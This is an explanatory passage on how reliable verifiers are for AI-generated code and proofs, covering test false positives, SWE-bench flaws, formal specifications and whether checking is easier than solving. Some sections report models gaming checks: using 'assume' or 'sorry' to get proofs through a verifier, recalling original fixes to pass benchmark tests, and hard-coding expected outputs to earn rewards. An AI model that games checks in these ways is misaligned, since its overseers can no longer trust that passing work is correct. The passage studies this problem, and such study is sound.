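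Bay and Yearick measured this limit using 256 answers to each of 500 MATH problems from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Coverage reached 88%, while voting accuracy levelled off at about 45% after 64 samples. The model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, so more than half of the vote's successes came from problems where the correct answer was the most common one but made up no more than half of the samples.

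A verifier that judges each answer separately can find a correct answer even when it is rare. In *Heimdall* (2025), voting on competition problems levelled off at about 70%. A model trained to check solutions did better but fell further behind an oracle as the number of samples grew.

### The ceiling set by false positives

Tests can also find one correct program among thousands, but they accept some wrong ones too. Let s be the share of correct candidates that a verifier accepts, and f the share of wrong candidates that it accepts. In a large batch, a fraction ps of all candidates is both correct and accepted, while a fraction (1 − p)f is wrong and accepted. An accepted candidate is therefore correct with probability

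ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

The number of candidates does not appear in this formula because drawing more of them adds correct and wrong candidates to the accepted set in the same proportion. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the same relation for a verifier that never rejects a correct answer (s = 1). The table gives some results for such a verifier.

| Success rate p | Wrong candidates accepted, f | Accepted candidates that are correct |
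|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 67% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 99% |
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 2% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 0.0001% | 99% |

If tests reject 99.5% of wrong programs and the generator solves a problem once in a hundred tries, two thirds of the accepted programs are correct. If the generator succeeds once in 10,000 tries, only 2% are correct. For 99% of accepted programs to be correct, the share of wrong programs the tests accept (f) has to be about a hundredth of the generator's success rate per try (p). Harder problems therefore need stricter verifiers as well as more samples.

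The ceiling takes a while to matter. Iyengar shows that if a system draws N candidates and submits an accepted one at random, its chance of success is the ceiling multiplied by the chance that the verifier accepts anything:

[ps / a] × [1 − (1 − a)ᴺ], where a = ps + (1 − p)f

For the first row of the table above, this gives:

| Candidates drawn | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one is correct | 10% | 63% | 100% |
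| The system submits a correct one | 9% | 52% | 67% |
| The system submits a wrong one | 5% | 26% | 33% |
| The verifier accepts nothing | 86% | 22% | 0% |

With ten candidates, the system succeeds almost as often as it would with a perfect verifier. With a thousand, it would solve the problem nearly every time if the verifier were perfect, but with the real verifier it submits a wrong answer one time in three.

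The formula also means that a system gains nothing by drawing more candidates after one has passed, unless it has another way to compare them. In simulations based on CodeContests results, Iyengar found that stopping at the first accepted program saved 5% to 25% of the budget with almost no loss of success. Using the saved budget on unsolved problems raised the success rate by about half a percentage point.

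Combining several checks can lower f if they make different mistakes. Two independent checks that each accept 0.5% of wrong candidates would together accept only 0.0025%. In practice, different checks often make the same mistakes. Iyengar examined eight language-model judges' verdicts on 11,015 wrong answers to MATH problems and found that a third of the answers were each accepted by at least six judges.

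### Weaker models and the cost of mistakes

Stroebl and colleagues asked whether a weak model could match a strong one by drawing enough samples. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python tasks with extended versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, that have many more tests. The original tests served as the verifier, and the extended tests checked whether accepted programs were correct. They drew at least 200 samples per task on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+, from models ranging from small open ones to GPT-4o.

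One task asks for the positive numbers in a list. A model's program found them but also rounded them down to whole numbers. It passed the original tests, which contained only whole numbers, and failed the extended ones.

The weaker the model, the larger the share of its accepted programs that were wrong. If a strong model is right 90% of the time on its first try, and only 85% of a weak model's accepted programs are correct, no amount of sampling will let the weak model catch up. Many of the weaker models were in this position compared with GPT-4o. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks analysed, fewer than 90% of accepted programs were correct.

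Stroebl and colleagues then added a penalty for mistakes. A correct program earned 1 point, a wrong one that passed lost between 0 and 8 points, and finding no passing program scored 0. When a wrong program lost 4 points, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four models in this comparison, even though the scoring did not penalise additional attempts.

This is consistent with the formula, in which the number of attempts makes no difference, because the formula describes a single problem and a benchmark contains many. The generator solves the easy problems within a few tries, so later tries go mostly to hard ones, where false positives are more common.

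Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model based on Llama 3.1 8B. It solves 87% of attempts at easy tasks, which make up 58% of the total, and 13% of attempts at hard ones. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. Working through these figures gives:

| Attempt | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a task still unsolved at this point is hard | 42% | 83% | 97% |
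| Chance that a program accepted on this attempt is wrong | 16% | 42% | 58% |

If accepting a wrong program does as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, the system should stop after two attempts, because a program accepted on the third is more likely to be wrong than right. If the harm is four times the benefit, it should stop after one attempt, and if the harm is ten times the benefit, it should make none.

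The best limit on the number of attempts varies by model. For the Code Llama models, false positives became more common only gradually, so more attempts were worthwhile when mistakes did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference.

### Newer models and tests written by models

The strongest model in that study was GPT-4o, from 2024, and the verifier was a set of human-written tests. Iyengar reanalysed the same HumanEval samples and found that f, the share of wrong programs that pass the tests, rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak open model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Stronger models make subtler mistakes, which simple tests are less likely to catch.

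This is consistent with the finding that a larger share of weaker models' accepted programs are wrong. Suppose the strong model is right 90% of the time and the weak one 10%. With those values of f, 97% of the strong model's accepted programs are correct, compared with 88% of the weak model's. The strong model's advantage comes entirely from making fewer mistakes. If it could solve a problem only 1% of the time and its wrong programs still passed 31% of the time, only 3% of its accepted programs would be correct. A better generator may therefore need a better verifier once it moves on to harder problems.

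More thorough tests let through far fewer wrong programs. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) checked repairs to faulty programs by newer models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking. Of 216 repairs that had passed the tests in LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems, only four (1.85%) failed the full hidden tests on the website LeetCode. Fixing one bug is easier than writing a whole program, so this result does not show how the same tests would perform on problems that the models rarely solve.

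Stroebl and colleagues left open what happens when a model writes the tests. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) studied this with four recent models. Each model wrote tests from a specification alone, and the researchers ran the tests on a correct program written by a human and on incorrect programs for the same request.

| Model that wrote the tests | Tests that accepted the correct program | Tests that rejected a wrong program |
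|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 55.9% | 13.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 35.5% | 68.5% |
| GPT-5.6 | 30.1% | 50.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 42.2% | 83.5% |

A verifier is informative only if it accepts correct programs more often than wrong ones, so the two figures in a row must add up to more than 100%. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026), which studies how to divide attempts among many problems, relies on the same condition. GLM-5.2's tests meet this condition and Kimi K3's barely do. The other two models' tests do not, so passing them would not make a program more likely to be correct. The figures for wrong programs are very uncertain because they come from only 7 to 20 software projects per model, all ones where that model had also written a wrong program. The figures for correct programs are more certain, and they show that even strong models often write tests that a correct program fails.

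Much of the trouble seems to come from gaps in the specification, which the model fills with guesses. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) compared tests based on written rules with tests that a model wrote freely. Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, three Claude models of increasing size, solved 38%, 38% and 54% of the tasks in one try. All three levelled off at 62% with freely written tests and reached 100% with rule-based tests. A program that passed all the freely written tests was correct only about half the time. On four new tasks, the success rates were 61% with rule-based tests and 25% with freely written ones.

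If a better verifier is not available, a system can try to raise p instead. Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Self-Play*, did this with Qwen3-8B on contest problems it solved only some of the time. One copy of the model wrote related practice problems, each with a program whose outputs served as the answer key, and another copy trained on them before attempting the original problem. This raised the share of correct answers by 35 percentage points without any verifier for the original problem. The method beat the alternatives with every verifier tested, and by the widest margin with the weakest ones. It did not help when the model almost never solved the original problem.

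### When false negatives cost more than extra samples

If a verifier never accepts a wrong candidate, the system needs 1/(ps) draws on average to get a correct one accepted, where p is the probability that a draw is correct and s is the probability that the verifier accepts a correct candidate. A verifier that rejects half the correct candidates therefore doubles the average number of draws needed.

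If a verifier has false positives, its false negatives also lower the maximum accuracy. In the earlier example with p = 1% and f = 0.5%, 67% of accepted candidates were correct. If the verifier also rejects half the correct candidates, that share falls to 50%.

False negatives do the most damage when there is no chance to try again. Iyengar studied a coding agent that resolved 32.5% of issues in a version of SWE-bench with one attempt each. The rate fell to 25.1% when the agent submitted only patches that a language-model verifier rated at least 50% likely to be correct, because the verifier rejected correct patches and there were no other attempts to replace them. The best policy was to use no verifier for a single attempt, a lenient one for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

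Stroebl and colleagues were unsure whether any real verifier rejects every correct answer to a problem, but some come close. Brown and colleagues ran CodeContests tests on programs that the dataset lists as correct, and the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected at least one. Some of these problems allow several answers, but their tests accept only one. Other tests use inputs that the problem statement rules out. On SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of issues had tests that could give different results for the same program, and these tests sometimes rejected even the human-written fix.

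*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) gives a simpler example from a widely used checker for school mathematics problems. By default, the checker searches for the words "The answer is" followed by a number, so it marks many correct answers wrong when they are phrased differently. A model that always ends with "So she has 12 apples left" would fail however many samples it drew.

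## What makes code and mathematics checkable, and where their checks fail

Search needs a verifier that rarely accepts a wrong answer, and the strictest verifiers are for code and mathematics. Four conditions make an exact check possible. The answer has to be in a formal language, whose rules leave nothing to interpretation. Someone has to have stated what counts as correct. The check has to be cheap to run and give the same result every time. Finally, the verdict must depend only on the answer, whoever wrote it. Test suites and Lean, the proof checker, both meet these conditions:

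| Condition | Test suite | Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Formal language | A programming language such as Python | Lean's own language, for both the statement and the proof |
| Stated criterion | A list of inputs with their expected outputs | The statement of the theorem |
| Cheap, repeatable execution | Usually takes seconds, though a few tests give varying results | The same proof always gets the same verdict |
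| Verdict independent of the author | Compares only the outputs | Checks only the steps |

A proof in a mathematics journal does not meet the first condition because a mathematician has to read it and fill in the steps it leaves out.

The fourth condition allows an unreliable generator to produce reliable results. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that writing formal proofs suits language models because a made-up step does no harm: the checker rejects the proof, and the model tries again. This depends on the checker being correct. Lean checks proofs with its kernel, a program small enough for people to examine closely. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, finds many proof steps automatically with an SMT solver, a program that works out whether logical formulas can be true. This makes proofs easier to write, but Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ALGOVERI*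 that such solvers are very large programs with a history of bugs, and a bug there could make Dafny accept a wrong program.

### Tests sample behaviour, and proofs cover every case

In the earlier example, two test lists accepted Back, a program that goes wrong whenever the largest number appears twice. A third test would have caught this fault, but no set of tests can include every possible list. A proof can cover all of them, once someone has stated what the program should do. For any list of whole numbers with at least two different values, the output must:

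- be in the list
- be smaller than the largest number
- leave no number in the list between itself and the largest

Distinct does this for every such list, so a person or a model could prove it correct. Nobody can prove Back correct, because its answer for the list 5, 5, 3 is not smaller than the largest number. An attempted proof would fail even if nobody had thought of that list.

### How many accepted programs were wrong

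While building AlphaCode, Li and colleagues measured how often incorrect programs pass tests. From each set of problems, they picked 50 that their one-billion-parameter model had solved according to the tests, and read one accepted program for each.

| Problems | Tests per problem | Accepted programs that were wrong | Wrong or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS, a collection of coding problems | 21 | 60% | 70% |
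| HumanEval | 8 | 30% | not applicable |
| CodeContests, original tests | 12 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests, final version | 204 | 4% | 46% |

The average number of tests per problem is a poor guide to their quality, since some problems have far fewer than the average and some tests check nearly the same thing. APPS had more tests per problem than HumanEval, but twice the share of wrong programs among those that passed. The comparison is not quite fair, because the model drew 10,000 samples per problem for APPS and 200 for HumanEval. With more samples, a model passes the tests on harder problems, where false positives are more common.

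To reduce the share from 62% to 4%, DeepMind made new tests by slightly changing the inputs of existing ones, for example by adding 1 to a number or swapping two letters. The new inputs had no recorded correct outputs, so DeepMind ran 30 correct solutions on each input and kept the test only if all 30 agreed. It stopped at 200 new tests per problem or ten hours of processor time. It also removed problems from the validation and test sets if they still had fewer than five tests beyond the examples, or if all their tests had the same output, because a program that always printed that output could have passed.

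The new tests did much less to catch slow programs. In the final version, 42% of the accepted programs gave correct answers but were too slow for a real contest. Slow programs usually fail only on very large inputs. Codeforces does not show tests longer than about 400 characters in full, and changing a few characters in a short input does not make it long. All these percentages are rough because each comes from 50 programs, so 4% is two programs.

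This method also needs 30 correct solutions, which a new problem does not have. So DeepMind could use it to grade AlphaCode more strictly, but not to choose among the programs AlphaCode generates.

### Why SWE-bench Verified lost its value

Contest organisers write problems whose solutions can be checked with tests. Software developers write tests for one change, so those tests may not correctly judge another programmer's solution to the same problem.

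SWE-bench uses issues that the developers of 12 open-source Python projects have already fixed. The model receives the issue text and the code from before the fix, but not the tests. Its change must pass tests that the old code failed and others that check whether the change broke anything else. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these problems, with three engineers for each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. It became a standard measure of coding ability, but OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026.

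OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the models or the tests were limiting scores on the benchmark, after the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details missing from the issue. One issue in Pylint, a tool for checking Python code, is a request for diagrams that include type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the issue, so a working solution that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One issue in SymPy, a mathematics library, is about a function that misses one solution of an equation. The original change fixed this issue and two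 others, and the tests cover all three. Drawing more samples helps with such false negatives only if one of the candidates happens to match what the tests require.

A model can also pass the tests by remembering the original fix, because the projects are public and developers train models on them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue did not explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce details of original fixes from small hints, in one case just the problem's ID. The tests still produced the same result for the same code, but passing them was no longer good evidence that a model could fix an unfamiliar bug.

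OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. It later withdrew this advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. Many of the tests were again too strict, but human reviewers judged that the tests for 9.4% of the tasks checked too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete solution could pass. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only about 70% of the tasks were sound, the top model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

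### Whether a maintainer would merge the change

Even good tests cover only part of what a project needs. A maintainer, who decides which changes to merge, also considers whether other people will be able to read and extend the code.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 AI-written changes, most of which had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. To see how consistent their decisions were, METR mixed in 47 human fixes that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of those. Even after adjusting for this, they would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes had poor style, while others broke other code or did not fix the issue.

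The study used models from 2024 and 2025. Each had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a maintainer comments on it, so METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable changes.

METR found few false negatives. When maintainers reviewed changes that had failed the tests, they found a valid one for only one of 27 issues. This is compatible with OpenAI's audit because the audit covered only problems that a strong model often failed, where faulty tests are most likely to turn up.

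Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark around the maintainer's decision. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe how more than 20 maintainers spent over 40 hours on each task, turning their own standards into checks:

| Question | How FrontierCode checks it | Does this need a model's judgement? |
|---|---|---|
| Does the change work? | Runs hidden tests | Sometimes, to adapt the tests to names in the solution |
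| Do the model's own tests catch the bug? | Runs them on the old code, where they should fail | No |
| Does the code meet the project's build and style rules? | Runs the project's own commands | No |
| Does the change touch only what it needs to? | Limits the files and number of lines | Sometimes |
| Is the code clear and well designed? | A language model grades it against the maintainer's criteria | Yes |

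Adapting the tests avoids the problem with `get_annotation`, but it makes part of the check inexact. Maintainers mark some requirements as essential, and a change that misses any of them scores zero.

Tests of behaviour cannot catch some faults in code. One task required a function, `LOG_WARNING`, to print every warning in a program. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and printed the rest directly to the error stream. The output on screen is the same as if the function had printed every line, but if a developer later changes where `LOG_WARNING` prints, only the first line will move. The solution failed because the maintainer had made correct use of the function an essential requirement.

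Lu and colleagues found graded criteria harder to improve than tests. A test sorts solutions into right and wrong, so its author can examine each wrong verdict and correct the test. For a graded criterion, the author has to compare several working solutions and make sure that the better ones score higher. The maintainers also looked for loopholes by trying to get deliberately bad solutions to pass. According to Cognition, FrontierCode misjudges solutions 81% less often than SWE-Bench Pro does.

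Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) added larger tasks and more requirements that a prompt only implies. For example, if the prompt reports a bug in one part of the code and a similar part has the same bug, the model should fix both. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score, 45.5%, when the benchmark was released in October 2026. The maintainers also applied stricter standards than the projects had in the past. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, often because reviewers found that the original mishandled unusual cases. An automated audit found a security vulnerability in one of the originals.

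Other benchmarks put the whole specification in the prompt. One task in Terminal-Bench 4.0 asks for a replacement for part of a Python library, and specifies which functions it needs, what results it must match and that it must be at least 5,000 times faster. A program can check all of these requirements, but someone had to decide them first. As Cognition points out, users increasingly want to make an informal request and have the model work out the rest.

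### Formal proof moves the problem to the specification

A proof rules out errors on untested inputs, but the specification may still be wrong. Suppose a specification for finding the second-largest number in a list omits the requirement that the result be in the list. A program that subtracts 1 from the largest number would then satisfy the specification. For the list 10, 40, 20, 30, it would return 39 instead of 30, and a proof checker would correctly accept a proof that the program meets the two remaining conditions.

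AlgoVeri, a benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, measures how often a program passes the verifier without using the algorithm the prompt asked for. It covers 77 textbook algorithms, each with expert-written specifications in Dafny, Lean and Verus (a verifier for Rust programs). The model writes a program and a proof, and can revise them after reading the verifier's error messages. If the verifier accepts the result, a language-model judge checks whether the program uses the requested algorithm. In the table, the first figure in each pair is the share of tasks the verifier accepted, and the second is the share that also satisfied the judge.

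| Model | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 49%, 43% | 14%, 12% | 23%, 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56%, 40% | 26%, 25% | 9%, 8% |
| gpt-oss-120b, ten runs per task | 44%, 29% | 13%, 10% | 26%, 14% |

In Lean, the judge rejected half of GPT-5.3 Codex's accepted solutions. The judge can make mistakes too, so these gaps are estimates.

Some of the rejected solutions exploited features that let programmers put off part of a proof. The command "assume" makes the verifier treat a statement as true. If the statement contradicts itself, anything follows from it, and the verifier will accept any program. Lean has a similar command, "sorry", which stands in for a missing proof. These commands are easy to ban. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) did so by running Verus with an option that disallows them.

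Other solutions had valid proofs but used a simpler algorithm than the prompt requested. One task involves union-find, a method for tracking which items belong to the same group. Some programs left out path compression, a shortcut that makes later searches faster, but still gave the right answers, which was all the specification required. Similarly, a specification of sorting accepts both bubble sort and merge sort, although bubble sort is much slower on long lists. The CodeContests tests also accepted slow programs. A specification can include a limit on running time, but someone has to think to add one, and it makes the proof harder.

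Xie and colleagues call a specification sound if every correct program satisfies it, and complete if no incorrect program does. An unsound specification causes false negatives, and an incomplete one causes false positives. VeriContest contains 1,006 contest problems with specifications, programs and proofs. After human experts had reviewed the specifications, Xie and colleagues tested them on wrong outputs and found that 60 were incomplete. One was for a problem that asks for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 for both if the number is absent. The specification did not rule out other negative positions, so it accepted −9 and −8.

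Other benchmarks have similar faults. Zhao and colleagues cite an audit that found errors in 10% of the specifications in Verina, a set of verification tasks in Lean. They checked some of their own hardest specifications by removing one condition at a time and confirming that each removal allowed unwanted behaviour. For example, if a specification of sorting does not require the output to contain the same items as the input, a program can satisfy it by returning any sorted list.

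Models could write the specifications themselves, but they are much worse at this than at programming. GPT-5.5, the best of ten models on VeriContest, wrote a correct program for 97.5% of the problems, a correct specification for 57.2% and a valid proof for 13.8%. It produced all three for 6.8%.

### Long proofs of short statements

Models have produced far larger proofs with longer runs and more computation. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) presents the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Claude worked largely on its own for 11 days and wrote 13 million lines of Lean, proving 29,500 intermediate theorems.

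Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 129 pages and took months to check. Claude's proof is 13 million lines long, but Lean checks it, so a mathematician only has to confirm that the statement in Lean, with the definitions it uses, matches Fermat's one-sentence claim. Mathematicians usually state theorems precisely before trying to prove them, so much of the specification already exists.

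Proof checkers work for open problems too, because they don't need a known answer to compare against. Galois' *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* lists three problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that AI systems have helped to solve, and reports that AI has translated Fields Medal-winning proofs into Lean. DeepMind's method of adding tests, by contrast, could only work on problems people had already solved.

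One sentence can rarely specify everything a program should do. Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification company, instead chose the requirement that a program should not crash, which suits almost any software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of this kind for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026).

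The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for crashes by running programs on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs, though it can try only a sample of the possible ones. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs cover every input smaller than 64 megabytes at 239 of the points where OSS-Fuzz feeds data into the libraries. The proofs rely on a mathematical model of Linux running on a RISC-V processor, so they hold only as far as that model is accurate.

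These proofs are useful because attackers often exploit memory errors, but a program that never crashes can still give wrong answers. Front and Back never crash on a list of two or more numbers, so both would pass this check. Distinct would fail because, given the list 5, 5, it removes the repeated number, has no second value to return, and crashes. The check would therefore accept the two faulty programs and reject the correct one, unless the specification also ruled out lists with only one distinct value.

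### Does checkable feedback explain why AI advanced first in code?

In *Why Code, Why Now*, Zhimin Zhao (2026) argues that the feedback from a task limits progress more than model size does. Code has strict syntax, so a misplaced bracket can stop a program from running. Many errors are also local, and a compiler can point to the line where two types do not match. Programs consist of parts that keep their meaning when moved, so a model can reuse what it learns from one project in another.

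Zhao ranks tasks from 0 to 4 by the quality of their feedback. Image classification, with its noisy examples, is at level 2. Testing a program is at level 3, because tests can show that the program is wrong but cannot confirm that it is right, however many are run. Compiling a program and checking a formal proof are at level 4, where every answer gets a definite verdict.

METR's study allows a partial test of this argument because it compares two ways of judging the same changes. The success rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster when judged by tests than when judged by maintainers, which is consistent with Zhao's argument. However, the difference falls to 4.1 points, well within the margin of error, when the analysis includes only models that were the best available at release. METR calls this weak evidence.

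Proofs fit the argument less well. On Zhao's scale they get better feedback than tested programs, yet GPT-5.5 wrote correct programs seven times as often as valid proofs. This is partly because proofs take more work. Models have also seen far fewer examples of them, which Zhao and colleagues give as one reason for the poor results in Verus. So good feedback does not seem to be enough without plenty of examples. But the scale is meant to predict how reliably models improve with size and data, not how good they are at any one time, and the proofs for Fermat's Last Theorem and the 123 libraries suggest that models are improving quickly.

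The argument is less convincing about how models learn from this feedback. Zhao gives most of the credit to supervised learning, in which a model sees the correct next token at every step. A pass-or-fail reward gives only one bit of information about a whole program, and a model can earn it by hard-coding the expected outputs. Supervised learning clearly mattered for AlphaCode, since training on GitHub code doubled the share of problems its one-billion-parameter model solved. But a model also sees the correct next token when it trains on novels, so this alone cannot explain why code came first. Code may instead have come first because programmers usually compile and run their code before publishing it, which removes many errors from the training data.

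Reinforcement learning has also achieved more than this account suggests. o3 learned through reinforcement learning to check its programs against slower, simpler versions. Zhao replies that such models start from supervised training and depend on structured verification. That is true, but it makes exact checks important as a source of rewards as well as of clean examples.

Code had other advantages too. A great deal of it is public, and the people who build language models are programmers, who can easily judge the results and want the tools for their own work. Zhao's argument is theoretical and does not measure how much any of these factors contributed.

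## Whether checking an answer is easier than producing one

Few subjects have anything like a test suite or a proof checker. People who want to use generate-and-verify search in other subjects often argue that it should still work, because checking an answer is easier than producing one. That can mean three different things:

- Checking an answer takes less computation than finding it.
- A given model judges answers better than it produces them.
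- A model that has learned to check answers in one subject can also check them in another.

Any of these can be true without the others. For example, a computer can check a sudoku in very few steps, but a small language model may still check it incorrectly, and a model that checks algebra well may be no help in checking contracts.

P ≠ NP is a conjecture in computer science about computation, so it can't show how well a particular language model judges answers, even if the model's own answers agree with the conjecture. *Asking LLMs to Verify First is Almost Free Lunch* (2025) nevertheless assumes that checking is easier than solving for language models, on the grounds that most people believe P ≠ NP and that models' answers reflect majority views.

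### What P versus NP says about checking

A sudoku player fills a 9 × 9 grid so that every row, column and 3 × 3 box contains each number from 1 to 9. To check a finished grid, a computer goes through the 27 rows, columns and boxes, which takes 243 cell lookups, and confirms that the original clues are still in place. Solving the puzzle can take far more work, because if 50 cells are empty, there are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ ways to fill them.

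The difference widens as the grid grows. Checking a 25 × 25 grid takes 1,875 cell look-ups, but if 400 cells are empty, there are about 10⁵⁵⁹ ways to fill them. Good solving programs rule out most of these without trying them, but the worst-case time of every known method still grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size.

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, such as n² or n³. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can confirm a "yes" in polynomial time when given a suitable solution. "Does this sudoku have a solution?" is in NP because a completed grid proves that the answer is yes. Every problem in P is also in NP, since a computer can ignore the supplied solution and solve the problem itself. Nobody has proved whether the two classes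 are the same. In a 2018 poll by the computer scientist William Gasarch, 88% of 124 respondents believed that they differ (P ≠ NP).

If the conjecture that P ≠ NP is right, some problems are harder to solve than to check. But NP includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the conjecture has no bearing on how hard it is to judge an essay or a business plan.

Even for problems in NP, only a "yes" answer has to be easy to confirm. A completed grid proves that a sudoku has a solution, but nobody knows how to give a short proof for every sudoku that has none. Likewise, one input can prove that a program crashes, but proving that it never does may take far longer.

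The conjecture is also about worst cases as problems grow. Ordinary computers solve 9 × 9 sudokus in a fraction of a second, so checking a solution instead of finding one saves very little time.

*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) similarly treats a language model's reasoning problem as a search for a chain of deductions from the premises to the conclusion. If the chain has ten steps and the model has five options at each, there are almost ten million possible chains, but checking one takes only ten judgements. This helps only if the judgements are reliable. If the model is right about each step 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will judge all ten correctly only about 60% of the time.

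### Wei's asymmetry of verification

Many everyday tasks are outside NP altogether. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei compares how long various tasks take to do and to check:

| Checking compared with doing | Wei's examples |
|---|---|
| Much easier | Sudokus and crosswords; a website like Instagram; questions whose answers take hundreds of web pages to find |
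| About the same | Adding two 900-digit numbers; some programs that process data |
| Harder | An essay full of factual claims; a new diet that is supposed to be healthy |

Anyone can propose eating only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether this is good for people in general would take years. The Instagram example is less clear than the others, because a user can see within minutes whether photos load, but not whether the site stores passwords safely. The website is easy to check only if the specification leaves out much of what the engineers had to get right.

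Wei points out that preparation can make checking easier. With an answer key, anyone can mark a competition mathematics problem, and with enough test cases, anyone can check code without reading it. Sometimes preparation helps only a little. A list of famous Dutch footballers would settle most answers to "Name a Dutch soccer player", but someone would still have to look up a less famous name. Preparation also takes work, since someone has to solve the mathematics problem to write the key, but this is worthwhile when one key is used to check many answers.

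Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. A task is verifiable to the extent that:

- everyone agrees on what a good solution is
- checking a solution takes a few seconds
- a system can check many solutions at once
- the result of the check closely follows the real quality of the solution
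- the check can rank solutions, and not only pass or fail them

Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed, nearly all of which have the first four properties. Wei also notes that a benchmark without them would struggle to become popular. This weakens the evidence, because it leaves few hard-to-check benchmarks for comparison.

"Proportional" is also too strong. Proof checkers give more reliable verdicts than tests, yet GPT-5.5 was far better at writing correct programs than valid proofs. Factoring very large numbers is another difficult case. A computer can check the prime factors immediately by multiplying them, but nobody knows an efficient way for an ordinary computer to find them. This doesn't contradict the law, which covers only tasks that are possible to solve, but people often can't tell in advance which tasks those are. Factoring also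 lacks the last property on the list, since a wrong guess usually gives no sign of how close it was.

The law fits AlphaEvolve much better. One problem it worked on was to find the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons with sides of length 1, and a program can measure every attempt exactly. Wei adds that in a case like this it doesn't matter whether the method works on other problems, because the only aim is to solve this one.

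### The halting problem and the right to reject

Writing a program that halts, meaning it finishes instead of running forever, is an extreme example of a task that is harder to check than to do. Writing one is easy, since a program that prints "hello" is enough. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program halts.

If such a program, Decider, existed, a programmer could use it to write another program, Contrary, which reads the text of any program and runs Decider to check whether that program halts when given its own text. Contrary runs forever if Decider returns yes and halts if Decider returns no. When Contrary is given its own text, Decider's result is therefore wrong either way, so Decider cannot exist.

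Critics of the slogan "verification is easier than generation" use this example to argue that it isn't true in general. They suggest that people believe it because they are thinking of problems like those in NP, whose solutions are easy to check by definition.

One reply is that the comparison is unfair, because the generator can choose any program while the verifier has to handle every possible program. Someone who just wants a program that halts can reject whatever is hard to check and ask for another. For instance, they could accept only programs without loops or recursion. This rule rejects many programs that do halt, but a false negative only means drawing another sample, provided that the generator sometimes writes a program that passes.

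The person can also ask for evidence. Suppose the task is to produce a number that is the product of exactly two primes. The generator can multiply two 500-digit primes, but if it gives only the result, nobody knows an efficient way to confirm that the number has exactly two prime factors. If it also gives the two primes, a computer can quickly check that they are prime and that their product is the number. Similarly, a generator can submit a program with a formal proof that it halts, and a proof checker can check the proof.

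These replies work only if some useful answers are easy to check. For example, a person who rejected every diet with uncertain long-term effects would have few left. The halting problem shows that checking an answer isn't always easier than producing one, but how much this matters for a given task depends on whether the generator can put a useful answer into a checkable form.

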